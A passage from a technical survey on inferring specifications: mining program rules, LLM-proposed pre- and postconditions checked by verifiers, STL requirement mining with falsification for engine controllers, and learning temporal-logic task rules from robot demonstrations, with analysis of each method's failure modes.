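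Three years later the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 larger projects, using only hand-written specifications, and found a false-alarm rate of about 86%. This replicated the poor result for hand-written rules but did not retest how they differ from mined rules.

### Actual and intended behaviour

The main objection to mining is that a specification inferred from a program records what the program does, including its bugs. If the parcel robot collected two parcels on every round, a miner would learn the double pickup as normal behaviour, because the user's rule against it appears nowhere in the data. Observing the robot for longer or reading its source code would not help. The same objection applies to requirements mined from a model of a control system.

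Defenders of mining can answer that bugs are often rare departures from a common pattern. Mining works best for an API that many teams use independently, because one team's mistake then stands out from how the others use it. Ammons and colleagues found their two X11 bugs this way. But the bugs have to be rare. In that experiment, five deviating programs out of 16 were enough to hide the rule. If most programmers copy the same faulty example, the miner will learn the fault and flag the few correct programs. If a function exists in only one program, the miner has no other versions to compare it with.

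A specification mined from a program's current behaviour is enough for regression checking, which tests whether changed code still does what it did before. For example, a developer who rewrites a function to make it faster can check the new version against a specification mined from the old one. Any bug in the old version becomes part of the specification, so the check will also flag a change that repairs the bug. Someone then has to decide whether the change was an improvement, which requires knowing what the function was meant to do.

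### Language models that read the code

Researchers now also use language models to infer specifications from a program's text, without running it. The model writes preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy given the input. It also writes loop invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop, because verifiers usually need them to prove anything about loops.

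*Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as guess, verify and refine. A language model proposes specifications, and a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies them. If the proof fails, the software either deletes the statements at fault or sends the verifier's error messages back to the model for another attempt.

A proof covers every permitted input, so it is much stronger evidence than Daikon's test runs. But it only shows that the specification agrees with the code, and the specification came from the code in the first place. Suppose a shop wants to take 10 euros off every order of 100 euros or more, and a programmer writes this function:

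```
int total(int price) {
    if (price > 100) return price - 10;
    return price;
}
```

The comparison should be `>=`, because an order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount. A language model might propose any of these postconditions:

| Proposed postcondition | Verifier | Compared with the shop's intent |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at most the price | accepts | too weak, since it would allow the shop to charge nothing |
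| The result is the price minus 10 if the price is above 100, and otherwise the price | accepts | wrong for an order of exactly 100 |
| The result is the price minus 10 if the price is 100 or more, and otherwise the price | rejects | correct |

The verifier's results are correct for all three, but the only postcondition it rejects is the one the shop wants. A person who investigated the rejection might find the bug, but an automatic procedure treats it as the language model's mistake and either deletes the correct postcondition or prompts the model to change it to fit the code. Deletion also favours weak specifications, because statements that claim less are less likely to fail.

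Useless statements that pass verification also occur in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion*, describe a short C function with two loops. Existing methods produced statements for one loop that belonged to the other. Some of these passed the verifier but did not describe what the loop does, so a person would have had to remove them. The verifier also rejected a correct statement because it depended on a precondition that the language model had not written yet. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model check the statements before the verifier runs. The model checks them against the code, so it would also accept the wrong discount rule.

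Some specification languages also allow axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a misused axiom can invalidate the whole verification. They also found that the more capable language models sometimes avoided complex logical expressions, apparently to get the specification right. This may make proofs succeed more often, but could leave important behaviour unspecified.

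### How well the models do

Le-Cong and colleagues tested language models on 700 short Java programs. They measured how often the verifier could prove a model's specification and how complete the specifications were. To measure completeness, they made mutants, copies of each program with a small deliberate fault, and counted how many the specification rejected. A specification that only requires the result to be at most the price would reject few mutants of the discount function.

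With a plain request, the best model, GPT-4o, produced a provable specification for 11.2% of the programs. With worked examples and step-by-step instructions, the best model was DeepSeek-V3, at 16.6%. Repeated attempts with error messages and advice raised the success rate to about 20%, but it stayed below 10% for programs with loops. Many attempts failed because of simple syntax errors.

The models' success also depended on how the code was written. The researchers rewrote programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables. For 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions, depending on the model, the model succeeded on the original program but failed on the rewritten one.

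Completeness scores were much higher, mostly between 80% and 90% for the stronger models, but they mean little without the success rates. Code Llama scored 100% for completeness, but its success rate was 0.1%, or about one program in 700.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later methods have done better at producing specifications that pass the verifier. In *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026), a cheaper language model makes the first attempt and a stronger one takes over if that attempt fails. The method produced provable specifications for 67 of 72 Java programs, although only 58.2% of individual attempts succeeded on average. Its completeness score was 69.2%. Failed attempts may account for part of the shortfall, since tools that never produced a provable specification scored zero for completeness in one of the paper's examples. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*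 (2026) reports significant limitations when language models translate Python programs into specifications for a model checker, a tool that searches a system's possible states for violations.

These scores don't measure how often a language model treats a bug as correct behavior, because the test programs have no bugs. Le-Cong and colleagues kept only programs that they had checked against an English description of the task, which makes sense for a test of how well models understand code.

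On a faulty program, the completeness score could reward the wrong specification. Changing `>` to `>=` is a typical way to make a mutant, and in the discount function it repairs the bug. The wrong discount rule in the table rejects the repaired program, and the score counts this as detecting a fault. Recognising the change as a repair requires information from outside the code about what the function should do, such as a written description.

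## Requirements mined from an engine controller

Control engineers can often give a miner some information that a program's code does not contain, because they know what kind of rule they want and lack only the numbers. For example, they may want the air pressure in an engine to settle after a change in fuel, but not know how quickly their design settles it. In the method from *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013), the engineer writes the rule with letters in place of the unknown numbers, and an algorithm finds the numbers by simulating the controller together with a model of the engine.

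### A formula with gaps

Parametric STL is signal temporal logic in which letters may replace thresholds and time limits. A template for settling in a simulation of 20 seconds could be

G[t,20] (|e| < c)

where e is the difference between the pressure and its target. The formula requires the size of the error to stay below c from t seconds until the end. The engineer chooses everything except t and c.

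Many values of t and c will fit any set of simulations, but most are uninformative, like the claim that a car never exceeds 200 mph. The algorithm therefore searches for tight values, where a small further change would make the formula false on at least one trace. For many templates, raising a number can only make the formula easier to satisfy, or can only make it harder. For example, a car that never exceeds 100 mph also never exceeds 101 mph. For these templates, the algorithm can find a tight value by repeatedly halving the range.

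### How the search uses robustness

For a single condition such as "speed ≤ 120", robustness is the margin at that moment, here 120 minus the speed. A few rules extend this to longer formulas:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in its time interval.
- "Eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a car must never exceed 120 mph or 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and on one run it peaks at 110 mph and 4,495 rpm. The margins are 10 mph and 5 rpm, so the robustness is 5, the smaller margin. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) point out a weakness of this measure in a longer version of the paper with the same title: it compares miles per hour with revolutions per minute. Their software lets the user correct for this by weighting the parts of a formula.

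The search for a violation, called falsification, changes the simulation's inputs to push the robustness below zero. Without robustness, every simulation that satisfied the formula would look equally good, so nothing would indicate which inputs to try next.

### Two rounds on invented data

This example uses the settling template with c fixed at 5 kilopascals and t restricted to whole seconds. The middle columns show the size of the error in three simulations. After six seconds, the size stays at 1 or less in all three.

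| Simulation | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | Robustness if t = 3 | Robustness if t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary increase in fuel | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B: slightly larger increase | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C: much larger increase | 13 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

The first round starts with simulation A alone. The error is 7 at two seconds and 4 at three, so the tightest candidate is t = 3. The search then looks for a simulation that violates it. Simulation B satisfies the candidate, but its robustness is only half that of A, which suggests trying still more fuel. Simulation C has an error of 8 at three seconds and violates the candidate, so the algorithm adds C to the traces.

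In the second round, the smallest t that fits both A and C is 5. The search tries, say, another thousand simulations and finds no violation. The algorithm stops and returns G[5,20] (|e| < 5).

If c is also unknown, the same three simulations fit both "below about 8 from three seconds" and "below about 3 from five seconds". Both are tight, so the engineer has to say which number matters more. Jin and colleagues mined a settling requirement both ways for a model that controls the ratio of air to fuel in a petrol engine. The ratio settled to within 0.0075 of its target at time 1.244 when they prioritized speed, and to within 0.005 at time 1.405 when they prioritized accuracy.

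### Why finding no violation is not a proof

Suppose that at one low engine speed the pressure settles quickly but swings back to an error of 6 at nine seconds. The formula from the second round is then false for this controller. If the search never tries that engine speed, the algorithm returns the formula anyway.

The search can miss such a case because it considers only inputs that a few numbers can describe, such as the size and timing of a step. It also starts from several random points and moves towards lower robustness, so it can get stuck where no small change helps. A better search could reduce these problems but not remove them, because no algorithm can decide whether such a case exists for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. Some tools can prove that a formula holds for certain systems of this kind, but Jin and colleagues found that they did not scale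 to complex controllers.

They argue that a formula that survives extensive simulation is still likely to be close to the truth. Their results for a model of a four-speed automatic transmission support this for some templates and contradict it for others. When they mined the car's top speed and highest engine speed, four search settings all gave 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm. This was an easy case, since a driver reaches both by holding the throttle fully open.

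Another template required the transmission to stay in gear 2 for at least t seconds after shifting into it. In the 2015 paper, the answer depended on the number of random starting points:

| Starting points | Simulations | Mined minimum time in gear 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.1367 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.0586 s |

All three runs used the same model and template, and each ended because the search found no violation. The first two answers were therefore false, the first by a factor of about 18, and the third may also be wrong. Jin and colleagues explain that gears are whole numbers, so a small change in the throttle usually leaves the robustness unchanged and gives the search no direction to follow.

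The shortest stay occurred when the transmission shifted up from first gear through second to third. The researchers then used a variant of the template to look for a worse case, in which the transmission shifts briefly into second gear and straight back. They say they verified that this could not happen, but failing to find an example in this kind of search does not prove that none exists.

### What the engineers learned

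The researchers had imagined requiring the transmission model, a textbook example rather than an industrial product, to stay at or below 120 mph and 4,500 rpm. Simulation showed that the model exceeded both limits, and mining showed by how much. But mining records actual rather than intended behaviour, so an engineer who adopted the mined 155.5 mph as the specification would have accepted the violation as correct. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, which builds on the mining work, therefore treats specifications extracted from simulations as "de facto" ones that an engineer still has to refine into requirements.

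The hardest test was an experimental controller for the flow of air in a diesel engine. The model had more than 4,000 blocks, including lookup tables and switches. Its inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and its output was the pressure in the intake manifold, which feeds air to the cylinders. In the first experiment, the researchers applied a step change in fuel while holding the engine speed constant, and mined a limit on the peak pressure. The search found simulations that exceeded each of the first seven candidate limits, but none that exceeded the eighth. The process took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

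They then mined the settling behaviour. The designers had told them to prioritise early settling over a small error, as long as the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds the algorithm could fit the traces only by moving t almost to the end of the simulation, and even then the error exceeded the tolerance. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug, which Jin and colleagues traced to a wrong value in a lookup table.

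Mining exposed a fault by failing to produce an acceptable requirement. The template yields a requirement even for a signal that never settles, because almost any signal counts as "settled from just before the end" if the tolerance is loose enough. The designers had to recognise that requirement as absurd, and they could because they expected the pressure to settle and knew how much error was tolerable. If the oscillation had been small enough to stay within the tolerance, the mined requirement would have permitted it.

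The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. When the researchers mined requirements from the new version in 2015, the worst settling behaviour they found no longer showed the oscillation. That run needed 18 rounds and 100,828 simulations. For commercial reasons, neither paper gives the mined values for the diesel engine, so outsiders cannot judge how tight or useful the final requirements were.

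### What the template decides before any data arrive

Most of the templates came from discussions with designers and correspond to standard measures of control quality, such as peak value and settling time. This is a sensible source, but the algorithm only fills in numbers and does not check the rest of the formula.

The choice of template determines which faults requirement mining can reveal. The researchers used the peak-pressure template on the same faulty diesel controller as the settling template, and they report no sign of the bug from it. A limit on peak pressure does not determine whether the pressure settles afterwards. If they had stopped after this first experiment, they would have had a tight requirement backed by 13 hours of simulation, but they would not have detected the fault.

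A small mistake in a template can also hide a fault completely. Suppose an engineer leaves out the absolute value bars and writes G[t,20] (e < c). A pressure stuck 50 kilopascals below its target then counts as settled, because −50 is less than c. The search will not report the stuck pressure as a violation, because the run has very high robustness under this formula.

Time intervals need the same care. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a simulated car that stays below a speed limit during the formula's time interval but exceeds the limit afterwards. The run has a robustness of +0.42, so it counts as safe under the formula.

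Even a published template can be wrong for some uses. The general settling template in the 2015 paper is, in the notation used here,

G(disturbance → G[t,T] (|e| < c))

where T is the length of the simulation. This works for a single disturbance. But suppose disturbances arrive at 10 and 40 seconds and the controller recovers from each in two seconds. The rule triggered by the first disturbance is still in force when the second arrives, so it requires a small error at a moment when some error is unavoidable. The smallest t that fits is 32 seconds, because the error stays small for good only from 42 seconds onwards. The algorithm would report a settling time of 32 seconds for a controller that needs two. A correct template would end each obligation at the next disturbance.

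An engineer may miss such a slip even when rereading the template, since even trained people often misread STL. In 2013 Jin and colleagues described the condition in their own gear template as a shift out of gear 2, although it detects a shift into gear 2. The 2015 version corrects the description.

An automatic check for contradictions would not help much either. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) presents an algorithm that decides whether any signal can satisfy a whole set of STL requirements, provided that time is discrete and all intervals are finite. It can catch hard-to-spot contradictions between handwritten requirements. But requirements mined from the same traces never contradict each other, because those traces satisfy all of them, so requirements from bad templates would pass the check along with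 those from good ones.

### Learning the shape of the formula as well

One response is to let the algorithm choose the formula's structure. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 mining procedures from 21 papers and divides them into those that fill in a template and those that learn the whole formula.

Some methods in the second group try formulas in order of size until one separates good signals from bad ones well enough. Others build a decision tree that splits signals by simple conditions, such as whether x stays below 3 between seconds 2 and 5, and then translate the tree into a formula. Another method lays a grid over time and signal values, groups signals that pass through similar cells, and writes a formula for the boundaries of each group.

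These methods could find a pattern that no engineer thought of, but they depend on choices made in advance. The user of the decision-tree method supplies the types of test it can use. The user of the grid method sets the size of the cells. The resulting formula fits only the recorded signals if the cells are small and accepts too much if they are large. Most of the methods also search only part of STL, and formulas with "until" are particularly difficult for them.

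Many structure learners also have a different goal. They look for a formula that separates two sets of signals, which need not be a requirement. If all the oscillating runs in the data, and no others, happened to use a high engine speed, a formula that rejects high engine speeds would separate the two sets perfectly without describing oscillation. A settling template avoids this mistake because the engineer has already chosen settling as the property to require.

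Learning from a fixed set of signals can also miss behavior that those signals don't contain. The diesel oscillation was not in the researchers' initial data. The search produced it by running the model against a candidate formula. Of the approaches that Bartocci and colleagues reviewed, only the mine-and-falsify loop uses a model of the system in this way, and they recommend more work on such methods.

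Recent work has made it easier to learn a formula's structure. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses TLINet, a neural network whose trained parameters represent an STL formula. Training adjusts the formula's thresholds and time limits, as well as the probabilities of choosing "always" over "eventually" and "and" over "or". *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) reduces learning formulas with time limits to the easier problem of learning formulas without them, where existing tools can handle thousands of traces. Its logic has no numerical thresholds on signals, so for an engine someone would first have to decide which pressures count as "high" or "settled".

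Even with better algorithms, someone still has to judge the signals. The learner in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025), for example, starts from signals already labelled as desired or undesired. An engineer would have had to see the diesel engine's oscillating run and recognise it as a fault to label it correctly.

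## Task constraints inferred from successful demonstrations

Demonstrating a task is easier for people than labelling signals as good or bad. Someone who has laid a dinner table many times can do it again while cameras track the plates and cutlery, without stating any rules. A learning program then looks for rules that all the recordings satisfy.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson point out in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that successful runs are also safer to collect than failures, in which a robot could drop objects or collide with something.

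Successful demonstrations can show that a formula is too strict, because a correct formula would accept all of them, but they cannot show that a formula is too weak. Even the formula "true", which accepts every run, is consistent with them. A learner that has no labelled failures and no teacher to question therefore needs an assumption about how people demonstrate to justify preferring more restrictive formulas. For example, it might assume that people choose at random among the acceptable ways of doing a task, or that they try to save effort.

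### Why each success favours a stricter rule

Suppose someone lays a fork and then a spoon. A rule may require this order, or the order may be free. If it is free and the person chooses at random among all N acceptable ways of laying the table, each way has probability 1/N. A rule that the fork comes first would exclude half of them, so each remaining way would have probability 2/N. The demonstration is therefore twice as likely if the rule exists. Five independent demonstrations with the fork first would be 32 times as likely, which is much stronger evidence for the rule.

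This reasoning solves the problem of "true", because any narrower formula that also fits the demonstrations gets better odds. But the odds don't depend on why the person followed that order. If the forks are in the nearer drawer, the person may take a fork first every time, and after five demonstrations the calculation still gives odds of 32 to 1 in favor of a rule that does not exist.

Treating the five runs as independent choices is a mistake. If the person picked an order at random years ago and has kept to it, the chance that all five runs have the fork first is one half, compared with certainty under the rule. The five runs therefore favour the rule over the habit by only 2 to 1, the same as a single run would. Demonstrations from other people would help, unless those people all learned the same custom.

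### Bayesian specification inference

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), built a learner on the idea that a stricter formula gains more support from each demonstration that satisfies it. The learner assigns each candidate formula a probability by combining its plausibility beforehand (the prior) with how well it explains the demonstrations (the likelihood). They extended the method in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021).

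Every candidate joins rules of three types with "and". For the dinner table, they look like this:

- G clear: the person's wrists always stay clear of the centrepiece.
- fork_needed → F fork: if the meal requires a fork, the fork is eventually in its place.
- fork_needed → (¬spoon U fork): if the meal requires a fork, the spoon is not in its place until the fork is.

The researchers supply the list of possible prohibitions, the list of subtasks, the conditions under which each subtask matters, and the labelling function that turns positions into propositions. The learner only chooses which of the resulting rules to include in the formula.

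The prior works like a program that writes random formulas, including each possible prohibition and each subtask with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three versions for the order of subtasks. The simplest puts all subtasks in a single fixed sequence. The second shuffles the subtasks, then cuts the sequence after each one with probability 0.3. Subtasks within a piece must follow the order, but there is no required order between pieces. The third arranges subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before all those below it.

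With eight pieces of tableware, the second version gives about a 20% chance that the fork must come before the spoon and a 60% chance that the two have no required order, so the odds are 3 to 1 against the fork rule. If each demonstration with the fork first doubles the odds for the rule, it becomes more likely than no required order after only two demonstrations.

For the likelihood, Shah and colleagues assume that every rule halves the set of acceptable runs. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with k rules gets a weight of 2 to the power k, and one that violates the formula gets a small fixed weight. This weighting is based on the size principle, which they take from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people generalise from examples. The halving assumption requires no knowledge of the task, but it can greatly overstate the evidence. A fixed order for eight pieces contains 28 rules, one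 for each pair, so each demonstration gets a weight of 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Eight pieces can be ordered in only 40,320 ways, so by the size principle the weight should be 40,320.

The learner samples candidate formulas because there are too many to score all of them. It starts from one formula, repeatedly proposes a change, and tends to keep changes that raise the formula's probability. The share of samples at each formula approximates that formula's probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each set of demonstrations.

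### Results with a programmed agent

The first tests used an agent that the researchers had programmed to visit points on a map and avoid five threats, whose positions changed from run to run. Because the researchers knew the agent's rules, they could compare them with the learned formula. They divided the number of rules that the true and learned formulas share by the number of distinct rules across both, so identical formulas score 1.

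| What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Visit four points in a fixed order | With a larger set of demonstrations, the version of the prior with cut sequences recovered the exact formula. The version with trees had not done so after 30. |
| Visit five points, three of them in a fixed order | With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both versions. |
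| Visit five points in any order | With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was the most probable under both versions. |

The researchers also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same weight, however many rules it contains. Predictably, it favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration and excluded little.

The third task in the table tests whether the learner infers ordering constraints that do not exist, but under conditions that favour the learner. If the agent picks its route at random, the chance that it visits any two given points in the same order in all ten runs is 1 in 512. Five points make ten pairs, so the expected number of accidental orders is 0.6 after five runs and 0.02 after ten. The accidental patterns of such a programmed agent disappear as the data grow, but patterns that come from a person's habits, such as opening the nearer drawer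 first or following a custom, do not.

### Results with people at a dinner table

Six people then laid a real table while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. They gave 71 demonstrations, and the pieces they used depended on the meal. Marks on the table showed where each piece belonged. The researchers defined the true formula, which required people to avoid the centrepiece, place every piece needed for the meal, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

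With cut sequences in the prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With trees in the prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations had an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, and the other 67 had presumably followed a common way of laying a table.

Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% between learned and true specifications, but a formula can score that high and still reject correct demonstrations. The true formula has 12 rules: one prohibition, eight placements and three orders, since the learner also counts "large plate before bowl". A formula with all 12 rules plus the fork rule scores 12/13, or 92%, yet it rejects four of the 71 correct demonstrations.

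Those four exceptions should have eliminated the fork rule. The researchers say they set the penalty so that one violation would cancel four satisfying demonstrations. The formula with the fork rule would then get credit for 67 − 16 = 51 demonstrations, or 663 doublings at 13 rules each. The true formula would get 71 × 12 = 852 if every demonstration obeyed it, and the prior could not close that gap. Either the sampler never found the true formula or the software used a smaller penalty. The published equation, taken literally, does give a smaller penalty of about five doublings per violation, and the formula with the fork rule then wins easily.

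Shah and colleagues write that extra ordering constraints make a task stricter than necessary but do not cause incorrect behaviour. That is fair if a robot uses the formula to plan, because a table laid fork first is still correctly laid. But a monitor, another use they propose, would report a failure if the table were correctly laid in another order. Even when planning, a robot already holding a spoon could have to put it down to look for a fork.

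The extended method can also learn from failures, but including them did not prevent the same kind of error. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each objective was met. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that limit, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy. Neither is necessary for keeping losses low, but they explain that both often occurred in the runs that met the objective. Under the learned formula, a mission that turned back early without losing an aircraft would fail the objective.

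The unnecessary rules hardly affected the scores, because successful missions in the test set usually include an attack, and a formula that requires one therefore loses little. For this objective, the method's predictions on exercises held back from training scored 0.877 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of its three results. The researchers fitted the final formula to all 24 exercises, and it scored 0.959 on those same exercises.

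### Prohibitions that no demonstration tests

The opposite error is to miss a real rule because the demonstrations provide no evidence for it. Suppose a family never puts a knife within reach of a toddler's chair, but the toddler was away during the recordings. The rule then didn't restrict where the knives went, so the recordings are equally likely with or without it, and more recordings without the toddler would not help a learner infer it.

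Evidence also builds up slowly when a rule excludes only a few runs. If one acceptable-looking run in a hundred would break the rule, a single success favours the rule by 100 to 99. After 71 successes, the odds are only about 2 to 1, the same as the fork rule gained from one demonstration. This is a problem for safety because many important prohibitions concern things that people seldom do anyway. The learner may therefore get stronger evidence for an unimportant ordering of steps than for an important prohibition.

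Shah and colleagues' likelihood hides this problem, since it doubles the weight for every satisfied rule, including rules that nobody had a chance to break. If "no knife near the toddler's chair" is among the candidate rules, the learner will almost certainly include it. It will just as readily include "no knife near the window" if nobody happened to put one there. If the researchers didn't think to include the toddler rule among the candidates, no number of demonstrations will add it.

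*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) uses the principle of maximum entropy to compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a formula with how often random actions would, so it does not assume that every rule halves the options. If five demonstrations all satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy half the time, the formula beats "true" by 32 to 1, as in the fork example. If one of the five fails, the odds drop to about 2.6 to 1, so a single slip does not eliminate the formula. A prohibition that random actions almost never break gains almost nothing, which is correct because obeying it provides little evidence. However, the comparison does not separate habits from requirements, because habitual behaviour is not random either. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's conference paper, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas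 from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), adds that the method requires researchers to divide continuous space into discrete cells.

### Detours as evidence

Chou and colleagues assume that demonstrators try to keep some quantity low, such as the length of their path. Visiting a place, or visiting places in a particular order, may therefore be a coincidence if it doesn't increase that quantity, but a detour that increases it suggests a task constraint.

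Suppose the direct route from an office's mail room to a desk is 10 metres, but the demonstrator steers the robot 13 metres, around a newly laid carpet. The learner searches for formulas from the smallest upwards:

1. It proposes a formula that accepts the demonstration, say "true".
2. A planner looks for a cheaper run that the formula also accepts, and finds the 10-metre route across the carpet.
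3. The demonstrator would have taken that route if the rules allowed it, so the learner records it as a run that the formula must reject.
4. The learner proposes another formula, such as "never on the carpet". The planner finds nothing cheaper, and the search ends.

Jin and colleagues' requirement miner used a similar loop, but its search found runs that broke the candidate, which the learner then loosened. Here the learner tightens the candidate when the search finds runs that are suspiciously efficient. The learner thus makes its own negative examples, so no one has to demonstrate a violation such as driving across the carpet.

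People are not perfectly efficient, so the method has a tolerance, δ. A lower-cost run counts as evidence of a rule only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the carpet example, with δ = 0.1, the threshold is 13/1.1 = 11.8 metres, and the direct route counts. With δ = 0.4, the threshold is 9.3 metres, so the direct route does not count and the learner returns "true".

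The same reasoning can locate the carpet if nobody has marked it on the map. If the path bends in apparently empty space when a tighter bend would be shorter, something must be in the way. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard tool of optimisation theory, formalise the idea that no small change can improve a locally best path without breaking a constraint. The learner looks for region boundaries that make the demonstrations fit these conditions as closely as possible. Unlike Shah and colleagues' method, Chou and colleagues' learner doesn't need the regions in advance, but it still needs to know how many there are and what type of shape they have.

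In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal while avoiding two obstacles. From a single demonstration, the learner inferred that the mug came before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine came before the goal. The most efficient route on that floor plan passed the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so the demonstration did not show that this order was required. Adding a demonstration on a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, allowed the learner to infer the missing rule.

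Shah and colleagues' likelihood would have favoured the order from the start, because it gives a higher score to any order that the runs satisfy. Chou and colleagues' method ignores coincidental patterns that took no extra effort to follow, but it also misses real rules that happened to take no extra effort. Demonstrations in varied surroundings reduce both errors, and the second floor plan helped the learner more than any number of repeats on the first could have.

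### A test with human demonstrations

A harder test used two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. A simulated seven-joint arm had to press the button on a tap, grasp the cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup level once it was grasped. The researchers also gave the learner two irrelevant propositions, one about a second cup and one about a region where the robot could hand the cup over.

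The learner's third proposed formula was correct, and each proposal took about half an hour. Both demonstrations passed through the handover region, but the formula did not require this, because passing through added no cost and the search favored short formulas. Only one demonstration supported the rule that the button comes before the cup, because in the other the order did not affect the cost.

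Chou and colleagues say the learner's first formula requires the arm to keep the cup level after reaching the cup, but the formula they print requires this only after the arm reaches the customer, so an arm that followed it could spill the drink on the way. The weakness showed up when the planner produced a movement that tilted the cup and scored better on its objective. This check does not depend on anyone reading the formula correctly.

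The human demonstrations were far from optimal, so the researchers set δ to 0.7. A run then counted as evidence only if its cost was less than 59% of the demonstration's cost. With this much tolerance, the learner could miss any rule that forced only a small detour.

### What the guarantee covers

Chou and colleagues prove that their learner will return a formula that accepts every demonstration and makes each one optimal, up to the tolerance, if the formula language contains such a formula. They also prove that it will be the shortest. The proof requires the following, along with a known cost function and a tolerance at least as large as the demonstrators' real inefficiency:

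- The planner always finds a cheaper acceptable run if there is one.
- Each demonstration is locally the best way to carry out the demonstrator's choices about which regions to visit and avoid.
- The true formula, regions and cost are among those the learner can consider.

The first condition fails in the paper's test with the arm, which used a faster planner that can miss better runs. If the planner misses one, the learner stops too early with a formula that is too weak. Even when every condition holds, the method guarantees only that the formula explains the demonstrations. The first coffee formula explained them but was still too weak.

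Errors are more likely when the cost function is also unknown. In one test in the conference paper, a simulated quadrotor must visit three regions around a building without hitting it, and the learner must infer the regions, the formula and the cost function together. After one demonstration, the learner confused the building with one of the regions to visit. A second demonstration corrected this, and with all four the learner also recovered the cost function exactly. When the cost function is unknown, Chou and colleagues cannot guarantee in general that the search will end.

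Inefficient habits are a further difficulty. If a demonstrator always takes the 13-metre route because it passes a friend's office, the learner will look for a rule against the shorter one. The tolerance should protect against this, and the researchers suggest estimating it from repeated demonstrations. They fitted a statistical distribution to the costs of 25 runs of one task to estimate the lowest possible cost. The estimate was 3.248, against a true value of 3.25, and it gave a δ of 0.008, against a true value of 0.007. But in that test the runs varied around the best path. The procedure estimates inefficiency from the variation between runs, so if someone takes the same long route every time, the nearly identical costs will make that route look almost optimal.

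### Rewards and imperfect recordings

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) also uses more efficient runs as evidence, but it replaces the planner with a robot that learns by trial and error. The robot earns a reward for doing its task. A mining program then looks for a formula that every expert demonstration satisfies and that as many of the robot's earlier runs as possible violate. The robot trains again under that formula, and the two steps alternate. The formula "true" scores zero because no run violates it. The mining program changes and recombines formulas at random and keeps the best, so it needs no templates, though it penalises long formulas.

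The approach violated constraints less often than existing ones on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, and its rewards were comparable to the experts'. The researchers also transferred a learned constraint to a real robot that had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it. The hole was tilted in a way that the demonstrations had not covered.

A single violation by an expert reduces a formula's score to zero. This would have eliminated the fork rule, but it would also eliminate a correct rule if one demonstrator slipped. Consistent habits can still be mistaken for rules. Suppose a cautious expert never moves faster than 0.3 metres per second, while the robot earns more reward by going faster. "Always below 0.3" then perfectly separates the expert's runs from the robot's, although nobody requires it. A robot that followed this rule would still perform well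 on the measures of success, since it would complete the task without breaking any real rule, only more slowly than necessary.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses recordings that contain errors, such as a pickup that a sensor missed. Its learner uses labelled failures as well as successes. For each recording, it considers every trace that differs from the recording in at most k facts, where the user chooses k. A formula fits a success if it accepts at least one of these traces, and it fits a failure if it rejects at least one. In tests with known target formulas, the learned formulas were closer to the targets than those from existing methods that assume the recordings are correct.

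The extra tolerance also makes correct data less informative. In the parcel robot's case, the user's rejection of "pickup; pickup; deliver" ruled out the response formula, G(pickup → F deliver), which allows the double pickup. With k = 1, the learner also considers "pickup; pickup; idle", in case the sensor reported a delivery that never took place. The response formula rejects this version, as the user's label requires, so the label no longer rules out the formula, even if the sensor was working perfectly.

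## Robot rules learned from yes-or-no answers

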